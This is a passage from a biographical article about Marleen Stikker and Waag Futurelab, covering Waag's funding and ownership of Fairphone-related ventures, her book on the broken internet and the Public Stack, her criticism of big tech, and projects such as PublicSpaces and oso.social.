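Stikker said the campaign had reached a point where it could inform people and make them feel guilty, but nobody took up the challenge. Van Abel decided they would have to do it themselves. The start-up capital came from Waag Products, a company in which Stikker held shares, and from Bethnal Green Ventures, a British fund for social innovation. Customers supplied most of the rest by paying in advance for 25,000 phones. When Stikker spoke to Netkwesties, the factory was about to deliver them, and Fairphone was a separate company with 25 employees.

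Waag supplied the research, the campaign and the people who started Fairphone, and Waag Products supplied part of the money. Stikker directed the foundation and invested in Fairphone indirectly, through Waag Products. She did not give the size of Waag Products' holding, so her own share is unclear. She did not expect Fairphone to conquer the market, and said it would be a success if the large manufacturers adopted its approach. A decade later, Waag's policy plan described Fairphone as a symbol of fair technology, a more modest claim than saying the industry had followed its example.

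### Subsidies, shares and a dispute about openness

According to Stikker, Waag had no starting capital and no subsidy in its first years. But Paradiso, De Balie and Rabobank supported it financially, and it rented the ground floor of the Waag building to a restaurant for a percentage of the turnover.

Waag later received substantial public funding. By the time of the Netkwesties interview, it had about 50 employees and received half a million euros a year from the Dutch fund for the creative industries, for which it had to reapply every two years. The city of Amsterdam paid a multi-year subsidy for public events, the fablab and international exchange. At least 60 per cent of Waag's income was direct funding for research, a mix of public and private money that included European research programmes and work for companies.

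In 2002 Stikker set up Waag Products BV alongside the foundation to bring inventions to market. She owned 30 per cent of it and said that much of her own capital was in it. Martin Simon, a social investor who also ran the company, held another 30 per cent, and employees and management owned the rest. Waag Products owned all of Multimediatafels, the story-table company. It also took shares in Pilotus, which made communication software for people with learning disabilities, in Mediagilde, an incubator for creative start-ups, and in Culturegrid, which connected cultural organisations to the internet.

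Stikker wanted this structure to protect the foundation's research from commercial pressure while letting good ideas grow. If Waag Products made a profit, part of it was to go into a research fund at the foundation. She said in the interview that so far there had been only investment and no profit to share.

Stikker led a subsidised foundation that developed prototypes and owned part of a company that brought some of them to market. She had also been that company's director for its first three years. Netkwesties asked whether one person could properly do both jobs. She thought people were right to keep asking. In her defence, she pointed to the foundation's supervisory board and the careful choice of investors, and added that Waag did not develop products with public money.

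That last argument depends on where research ends and product development begins. By her own account, the foundation took inventions as far as a good prototype, and it did the research for Fairphone before a company paid for the phone's development. Public money probably paid for some of the work that made the products possible, even if it may not have paid for the products themselves.

In its anniversary overview of DDS, Netkwesties went further and wrote that Stikker had refused its request for openness about the companies and her stake in them. It compared her with Flint, who had taken DDS into private hands. The criticism about her stake is hard to reconcile with the interview, in which she gave the exact percentage. The criticism is fairer about the accounts, because neither the foundation nor Waag Products put its annual reports online. She replied that anyone could get them from the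 Chamber of Commerce, which charges a fee. When the interviewer insisted that a "social" company should be fully transparent, she agreed that there was room for improvement.

The comparison with Flint only goes so far, because Waag's companies stood next to a foundation that carried on with its own work.

### A Futurelab on four-year grants

Waag was first called the Society for Old and New Media, then Waag for Old and New Media, Waag Society and finally Waag Futurelab. "Futurelab" is also a category in the national arts budget. Waag has filled that role since 2021 in the basic infrastructure for culture, through which the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science funds selected institutions for four years at a time. A Futurelab must present design and technology of national or international importance and organise a programme around current social questions.

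The ministry has renewed the grant for 2025 to 2028, and the Amsterdam Fund for the Arts has awarded one for the same period, according to Waag's *Technology is not neutral*. The rest of Waag's funding comes from projects for the European Commission and others. Waag had about 60 employees at the start of 2024.

Waag's finances have been less secure than its reputation. Its *Jaarverslag 2024* (2025) attributes that year's loss to lower income than budgeted and reports that costs stayed under control. Neither Stikker nor the supervisory board gives the amount in the report. Waag had nevertheless started the four-year period with negative equity and made up the deficit by the end. The board now wants more varied sources of income, including a scheme for donors. It would also like to use the ground floor for exhibitions and events one day, an idea Stikker had suggested to Netkwesties ten years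 earlier. Waag now publishes its annual reports online, most recently the one for 2025.

Waag's work now extends well beyond the internet. Its *Research Agenda '25* (2026), which covers the years to 2028, sets out four kinds of resilience that research should strengthen: economic, social, planetary and technological. Projects begin with exploration, often by artists and scientists together, then move to experiments with prototypes. In a third phase, Waag tries to get the promising ones into wider use. It prefers "spreading" to scaling up, which is understandable after the Reading Table company. Spreading lets other people adopt and adapt an idea without one organisation having to grow.

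Waag used this method in a project near the Tata Steel works in IJmond, on the North Sea coast, where a local action group films the factory site. In 2024 Waag and the University of Amsterdam held meetings with residents to develop an AI tool that automatically picks out suspicious clouds in the footage, which residents would otherwise have to find by watching hours of video. Residents can show the recordings to the authorities.

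Waag also tries to run its own office on the principles it recommends. Its *ICT Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the first full account of its computer systems, lists open-source replacements for Google Drive, Slack, Trello and YouTube, most of them on servers that Waag rents from European companies. The designers still depend heavily on Adobe's programs, and most of the office uses Apple computers, although the 2024 policy plan had stated that only finance and personnel still used proprietary software. Waag planned a trial in 2026 to find out whether everybody could work on Linux, the open-source operating system that its technical staff already use.

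### What the director does now

Stikker is the managing director and answers to a supervisory board. She signs the annual report and is responsible for the whole organisation, but she no longer leads it with only a small group. The management team took on more policy work in 2024 and gained a director of human resources.

She also speaks for Waag less often than she used to. About half the employees have had training in public speaking, and in 2024, for the first time, colleagues made more media appearances for Waag than she did. Waag insisted that it "cannot be reduced to just one person" in the introduction to an interview with her for its thirtieth anniversary.

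In 2026 Waag made Judith Veenkamp research director, with a seat on the management team. Veenkamp had joined in 2017 and led the lab where residents measure their own surroundings. Her appointment brought all of Waag's research under one leadership, and Stikker said she had been "building toward" it for a long time. The previous research director, Sander van der Waal, became strategy director, with the task of turning research into policies, products and European partnerships.

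These posts cover much of the work a founder might otherwise keep for herself, and would make it easier for someone else to run Waag one day. But Waag did not present either appointment as preparation for Stikker's departure, and named no successor.

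## Her public argument, advisory posts and honours

In 2019 Stikker published *Het internet is stuk*, whose full title translates as "The internet is broken (but we can fix it)". The book opens with a guest lecture she gave at the University of Amsterdam in 2017. A student interrupted her and demanded to know how the "cyberhippies" of 25 years earlier had failed to see that the internet would become society's drain.

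### The internet is broken

The book starts from the claim that technology is not neutral because it reflects the values of the people who design it, so it matters who those people are. Stikker concludes that companies caused the loss of privacy by making immoral choices in the interest of their shareholders, and that this loss is not inherent in the internet.

She applied the same idea to data in an essay from about 2019, *open de black box*. An air-quality reading means little until somebody calibrates it. A database that offers three sexual orientations influences how people describe themselves, and may leave some of them out. She argued that anyone who defines such categories is interpreting reality and should have to account for it.

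The middle step of Stikker's argument is that scientists, hackers, artists and activists had explored most of the possibilities of computer networks before companies moved in during the late 1990s. In the 1980s, environmental, peace and human rights groups already used networks such as PeaceNet and GreenNet, some of which reached deep into Africa and South America. In her account, the internet had been a commons, a resource that a community maintains for its own use, but within a few years it became an overheated marketplace. She uses DDS as her model of that earlier internet.

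Stikker admits that her own experience colours this history. She dates both the founding of Press Now and her first use of the internet to 1991, about two years too early. She also gives too little credit to commercial providers, which brought far more people online than DDS could with its jammed telephone lines. But the book is a useful corrective to the idea that a few visionary entrepreneurs made the internet social.

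She relies on the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff to explain what happened next. Zuboff traces "surveillance capitalism", in which companies collect data on people's behaviour to predict and steer what they do, to Google between 2001 and 2004. Stikker's example is a weather app with seven million users, of whom a million and a half agree to share their location. The company collecting the data then knows where they are even when the app is closed. Other companies combine this with data from fitness apps, social media and supermarket sensors to identify individuals and target advertisements at them. Stikker doubts that clicking "agree" counts as consent, and cites Carnegie Mellon University researchers' calculation that reading all the terms would take the average person 76 days a year.

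Stikker believes people have lost more than privacy. They have lost what she calls digital sovereignty, the right to act online within the law without having to answer for it, to manage their own data and not to be manipulated. She also thinks cities should control their own information and countries should be able to protect their democracies. She rejects the version of sovereignty popular with people who want no state, because she thinks individual freedom depends on a strong democracy.

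### How to repair it

Stikker concedes that the promise in her subtitle is somewhat boastful. She says there is no simple solution and that withdrawing from the internet is not an answer, since people need it for work and to claim benefits. She wants schools to teach practical and critical knowledge of technology, and engineers to share the design work with other disciplines and the public. She thinks governments should pay for alternatives, use them and regulate big tech much more strictly. She also wants an economy based less on competition and more on cooperation.

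One of her arguments for cooperation does not work. She uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police question two suspects separately. In her version, both get two years if they keep silent and three if they accuse each other. If only one talks, that suspect gets one year and the other gets four. She concludes that the best strategy is to trust the other suspect, but on these figures talking shortens a suspect's sentence by a year whatever the other does. Trust can be the better strategy when the same people meet repeatedly and can punish a betrayal, as in a second simulation she describes. She acknowledges that there is plenty to object to in drawing social conclusions from a mathematical model.

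Her better evidence comes from the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had managed shared resources for centuries. In 1517 a Swiss village decided that villagers could graze only as many cows as they could feed through the winter from their own land. This rule prevented overgrazing without a private owner or the state taking over. Ostrom found that such arrangements work when it is clear who belongs to the group, the people affected help make the rules, the authorities recognise the arrangement, and there are sanctions and an easy way to settle disputes.

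DDS would have failed part of this test, because its residents had no formal say in the rules.

### The Public Stack

Waag and its partners turned these ideas into the Public Stack, a framework for judging and designing technology. Engineers use "stack" for layers of technology that depend on each other. Waag's *How do we fix a broken internet?* gives the example of a WhatsApp message, which needs the app, a mobile network and a phone. Someone who replaces WhatsApp with a better app still has the same network and phone. Waag compares the stack to *spekkoek*, an Indonesian layer cake, in which one bad layer spoils the taste of the whole.

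Waag's *Public Stack Summit* (2018) listed thirteen layers, from raw materials to governance. Waag Futurelab's *Toolkit* divides the stack into four parts. The table sorts the thirteen layers into those parts and adds requirements from the 2018 list and the abstract of one of Stikker's talks.

| Part | Layers | What a public version needs |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Values, governance, policy, business model | Shared public values, governance as a commons, an ethical way of earning money |
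| Design process | No separate layer in 2018 | People who will use the technology help to develop it |
| Technology | Natural and human resources; hardware and infrastructure; firmware and BIOS, the built-in software that controls and starts a device; operating system; protocols, the rules by which machines communicate; data standards; applications and services | Open source, decentralisation, encryption, privacy from the start, no tracking |
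| Position of people | No separate layer in 2018 | People are citizens with rights and a real choice |

The 2018 version also compared three kinds of stack. Private and state stacks both use closed technology, but a private stack serves the market and makes its users consumers, while a state stack makes them subjects. The public stack is open and belongs to the commons, so Stikker's alternative to big tech is not a government-run internet.

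Stikker's motto, "If you can't open it, you don't own it", is a slogan of the maker movement, whose members build and repair things themselves. It applies first to hardware, where manufacturers glue parts together so that they break when somebody tries to replace them, or cancel the warranty of anyone who unscrews the case. In her essay she extends the complaint to software and AI, arguing that democratic oversight is impossible if companies keep the workings secret.

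The framework is good for exposing weak spots that users rarely think about, but it is less helpful for choosing between two imperfect products because it does not rank the layers. In January 2026 International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, drew on it for a "democracy stack", a similar approach to public digital infrastructure.

### Big tech and AI

Stikker's recent public statements are mostly about big tech, and she mentions AI as one of the things it controls. On the television programme *Nieuwsuur* in November 2024, she called for European digital autonomy and more Dutch investment in knowledge and independent infrastructure, according to Waag's *Marleen Stikker joins Nieuwsuur to talk about digital autonomy*.

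She was sharper in a 2025 position paper for the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer), *Big Tech en de weerbaarheid van democratische rechtsstaat*. She wrote that, after the display of power by "Trump's tech-billionaires" in the White House, people had finally realised how completely they had surrendered to big tech. These companies decide what is allowed in online public debate, and she called their algorithms addictive and misleading. The Senate also heard her in person, along with the legal scholar Reijer Passchier and Marietje Schaake of Stanford University.

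On 30 June 2025 she discussed a new biography of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on public radio. Waag's *Marleen Stikker talks AI on NPO Radio 1* reports that she criticised Silicon Valley's ideas and brought up disinformation, AI's effect on the climate and the flows of money through the industry. In an April 2026 interview with the I4ADA Institute, which works on accountability in the digital age, she discussed the threat big tech poses to democracy and the need for open infrastructure.

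Her reasoning about AI is clearer in older texts. In the essay of about 2019, she wrote that if people lose their jobs to AI, companies are the ones taking those jobs away. She thought that whether AI will become smarter than people was the wrong question. In Ad Valvas' Covid-period interview *Build your own mail server, it’s really not rocket science*, she said that AI should not be developed to benefit "The Netherlands Inc".

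In the book she also quoted the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who thought predictions of "strong AI" about as plausible as a ladder to the moon. His comparison has aged badly now that AI is much more capable. Her point about companies does not depend on it, and arguably matters more if AI systems are powerful.

Stikker does not reject generative AI altogether. Waag Futurelab lists HAMLET among her current projects. The project aims to make the technology accessible to organisations of all sizes and concentrates on theatre, dance and game design.

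### Will anybody switch?

Her old colleague Geert Lovink raises a serious objection. He told Verhagen in *Het internet, maar sterk verbeterd* that he no longer believes consumers can bring about major change. In Verhagen's summary, consumers stay because the apps are addictive and easy to use, and their friends are on them. Lovink had already said in the University of Amsterdam's *The internet is headed for a point of no return* (2022) that the battle for a network run by citizens was lost "in spectacular fashion".

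Stikker accepts much of this. In the book's introduction, she counts everybody who thoughtlessly clicks "accept" among those who broke the internet. But later she writes that it is difficult to blame people for taking the easy route, and asks how somebody who left Facebook would keep in touch with friends. She argues that people expect online services to be safe because inspectors check their food and medicines, but the government has failed to provide similar checks online.

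Her answer is for public money to pay for alternatives and for public institutions to use them, so that no individual has to be the first to leave alone. By 2026 she was applying this to social media, with news and cultural organisations going first. When Waag launched its own network that October, she said that "complaining is pointless" and that the answer was to build it oneself, according to Waag Futurelab.

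This plan is better than telling people to delete their accounts, but it solves only part of the problem, because a newspaper that moves its articles to a new network cannot bring its readers' friends along.

### PublicSpaces and MeentCoop

Stikker helped found PublicSpaces, a network of broadcasters, cultural institutions and other organisations that want to depend less on commercial platforms. She was on its board in October 2026, according to Pakhuis de Zwijger, and the PublicSpaces conference site lists her at every annual conference from 2023 to 2026.

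The network has a method as well as a conference. Bogaerts and colleagues (2023) describe how it worked with the public broadcaster VPRO. An organisation looks for conflicts between its values and the digital tools it uses. It decides which to deal with first, then changes the settings, chooses another product or develops a new one. On 4 November 2026 the movement European.Social started in Berlin with more than 150 organisations and nearly 700 individuals, and PublicSpaces (2026) counts itself among them. They want social media infrastructure that does not depend on the dominant platforms.

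Stikker also helped establish the cooperative MeentCoop and sits on its board. *Meent* is the old Dutch word for common land, and she uses it in her book to explain the commons.

### Eurosky and oso.social

Eurosky is a European project for social media infrastructure. Its *About us* page describes it as an initiative of the Modal Foundation, a Dutch non-profit that grew out of the Free Our Feeds campaign. Eurosky uses the AT Protocol, the open technology behind the Bluesky network. An open protocol lets people on different services follow each other and move their accounts without starting again. Eurosky promises that nobody may use its data servers for profiling, and it wants to connect with ActivityPub, the protocol behind Mastodon.

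Individual donations and foundation grants paid for Eurosky's start. It expects to add money from cooperatives and the market, so its long-term funding is not settled. Its FAQ also addresses why a project for European independence uses American technology. Pakhuis de Zwijger mentions Stikker's involvement in Eurosky but no formal post. Her clearest connection is through Waag, which developed oso.social with Eurosky.

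The groundwork for oso.social goes back to summer 2025, when a coalition of media and civil society organisations met at the official residence of Amsterdam's mayor, Femke Halsema, and signed a declaration that they wanted to move from big tech to "public tech". In June 2026 Waag began a trial with *Follow the Money*, *De Correspondent*, *de Volkskrant*, *NU.nl* and *NRC*. According to Waag Futurelab's *Van big tech naar public tech in Waag’s Living Lab Open Socials*, participants can get help with their journalists' first accounts on Mastodon or Bluesky, run a Mastodon server for their readers, or design their own feeds. The Ministry of Economic Affairs pays for part of the work.

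Waag opened oso.social to the public on 23 October 2026 during Dutch Design Week. Earlier that year, Meta had censored all the performers at the launch party, and some had lost their accounts and followers overnight without explanation. Waag expects a beta version in January 2027.

Waag's strategy director, Sander van der Waal, presented the plans for the social platform on NPO Radio 1, in *Nieuw Nederlands social platform als tegenwicht tegen big tech*. He said that it would begin as something like Twitter. The platform is non-profit and is meant to send readers to the news organisations' own sites instead of holding their attention for as long as possible. Stikker directs the organisation behind it and is one of its public advocates.

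Some of the promises will be difficult to keep at the same time. oso.social promises no toxic content, and Waag says that no single party will be able to ban an account from the whole network. Moderators can remove a post from one server while the account remains on another, but somebody still has to decide what is toxic. Stikker faced this problem before, when a DDS resident posted a Nazi anthem.

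### Advisory posts

Stikker has held several posts alongside her job at Waag. Most involve advising or bringing people together rather than making decisions.

She co-founded Creative Commons Netherlands and PICNIC, an Amsterdam festival on media and technology that began in 2006. Creative Commons licences let authors allow others to copy and adapt their work. Her own book is available under one, and Waag Futurelab offers it as a free download in *The internet is broken* to mark the institute's thirtieth anniversary.

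She joined a high-level expert group that advised the European Commission on a research agenda for innovation in cities. An older PublicSpaces biography places the group under Horizon 2020, the research programme that ended in 2020, and lists her as a member of AcTI, a Dutch academy for technology and innovation.

The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences appointed her Professor of Practice on 28 January 2021. In the university's *AUAS students must be critical about digitalisation* (2021), she said the post took half a day a week, so she shared the guest lectures with Van der Waal and others. She wanted every degree programme to teach a critical attitude to digital technology, including those for teachers and financial controllers. She also wanted students to have a say in the systems the university bought and in what happened to their data.

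The University of Amsterdam's *What if we were the ones in charge of our technology?* still listed this post in October 2025, along with a seat on the Amsterdam Economic Board. Pakhuis de Zwijger's list from a year later includes neither, but it may not be complete.

For the Economic Board, Stikker worked on an agreement about the responsible use of data in the Amsterdam region. In an interview from about 2022 on the Openresearch Amsterdam platform, she said that just having organisations sign something would be the least challenging outcome, and that she hoped for joint projects. She questioned why large data centres should get priority for wind power the public had helped pay for. She argued that data should be a publicly managed utility like energy, and that organisations should collect less of it.

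The 2025 and 2026 lists both include the same two national posts. Stikker is a member of the Advisory Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (AWTI), which advises the Dutch government and parliament, though ministers do not have to follow its advice. She also chairs discussions for the Overlegorgaan Fysieke Leefomgeving, where government and interested parties consult each other on the physical environment. Pakhuis de Zwijger calls her the chair of this body, but the University of Amsterdam's "one of the chairs" is more precise. A chair can influence who gets heard, but the government makes the decisions.

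### Honours

On 12 August 2018 Stikker was the guest on *Zomergasten* ("Summer Guests"), a VPRO television programme in which one person spends three hours discussing film and television clips they chose. Her clips were about people's relationship with technology, from the pleasure of tinkering to the fear of alienation. In Waag's *Marleen Stikker guest at VPRO Zomergasten*, she said her central question was whether people could still determine their own future. According to the same announcement, Job Cohen called her "the mother of the creative industry" when he was mayor of Amsterdam. The broadcast led her to write the book.

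In 2019 the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom gave her the Felipe Rodriguez Award for her contribution to privacy and freedom of communication online. The award is named after one of the founders of XS4ALL.

Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU) awarded her an honorary doctorate on 11 November 2021 for her pioneering work in bringing technology and society together responsibly. Its Faculty of Humanities had nominated her. According to Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Marleen Stikker to receive honorary doctorate from VU* (2021), VU considers the humanities' perspective indispensable to the exact sciences and saw her work as combining the two.

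The University of Amsterdam's October 2025 profile lists no later award. It announces a second book for that year, *Internet Survival Guide*, about how people can regain control over technology. A year later, Pakhuis de Zwijger's profile mentioned only her first book.
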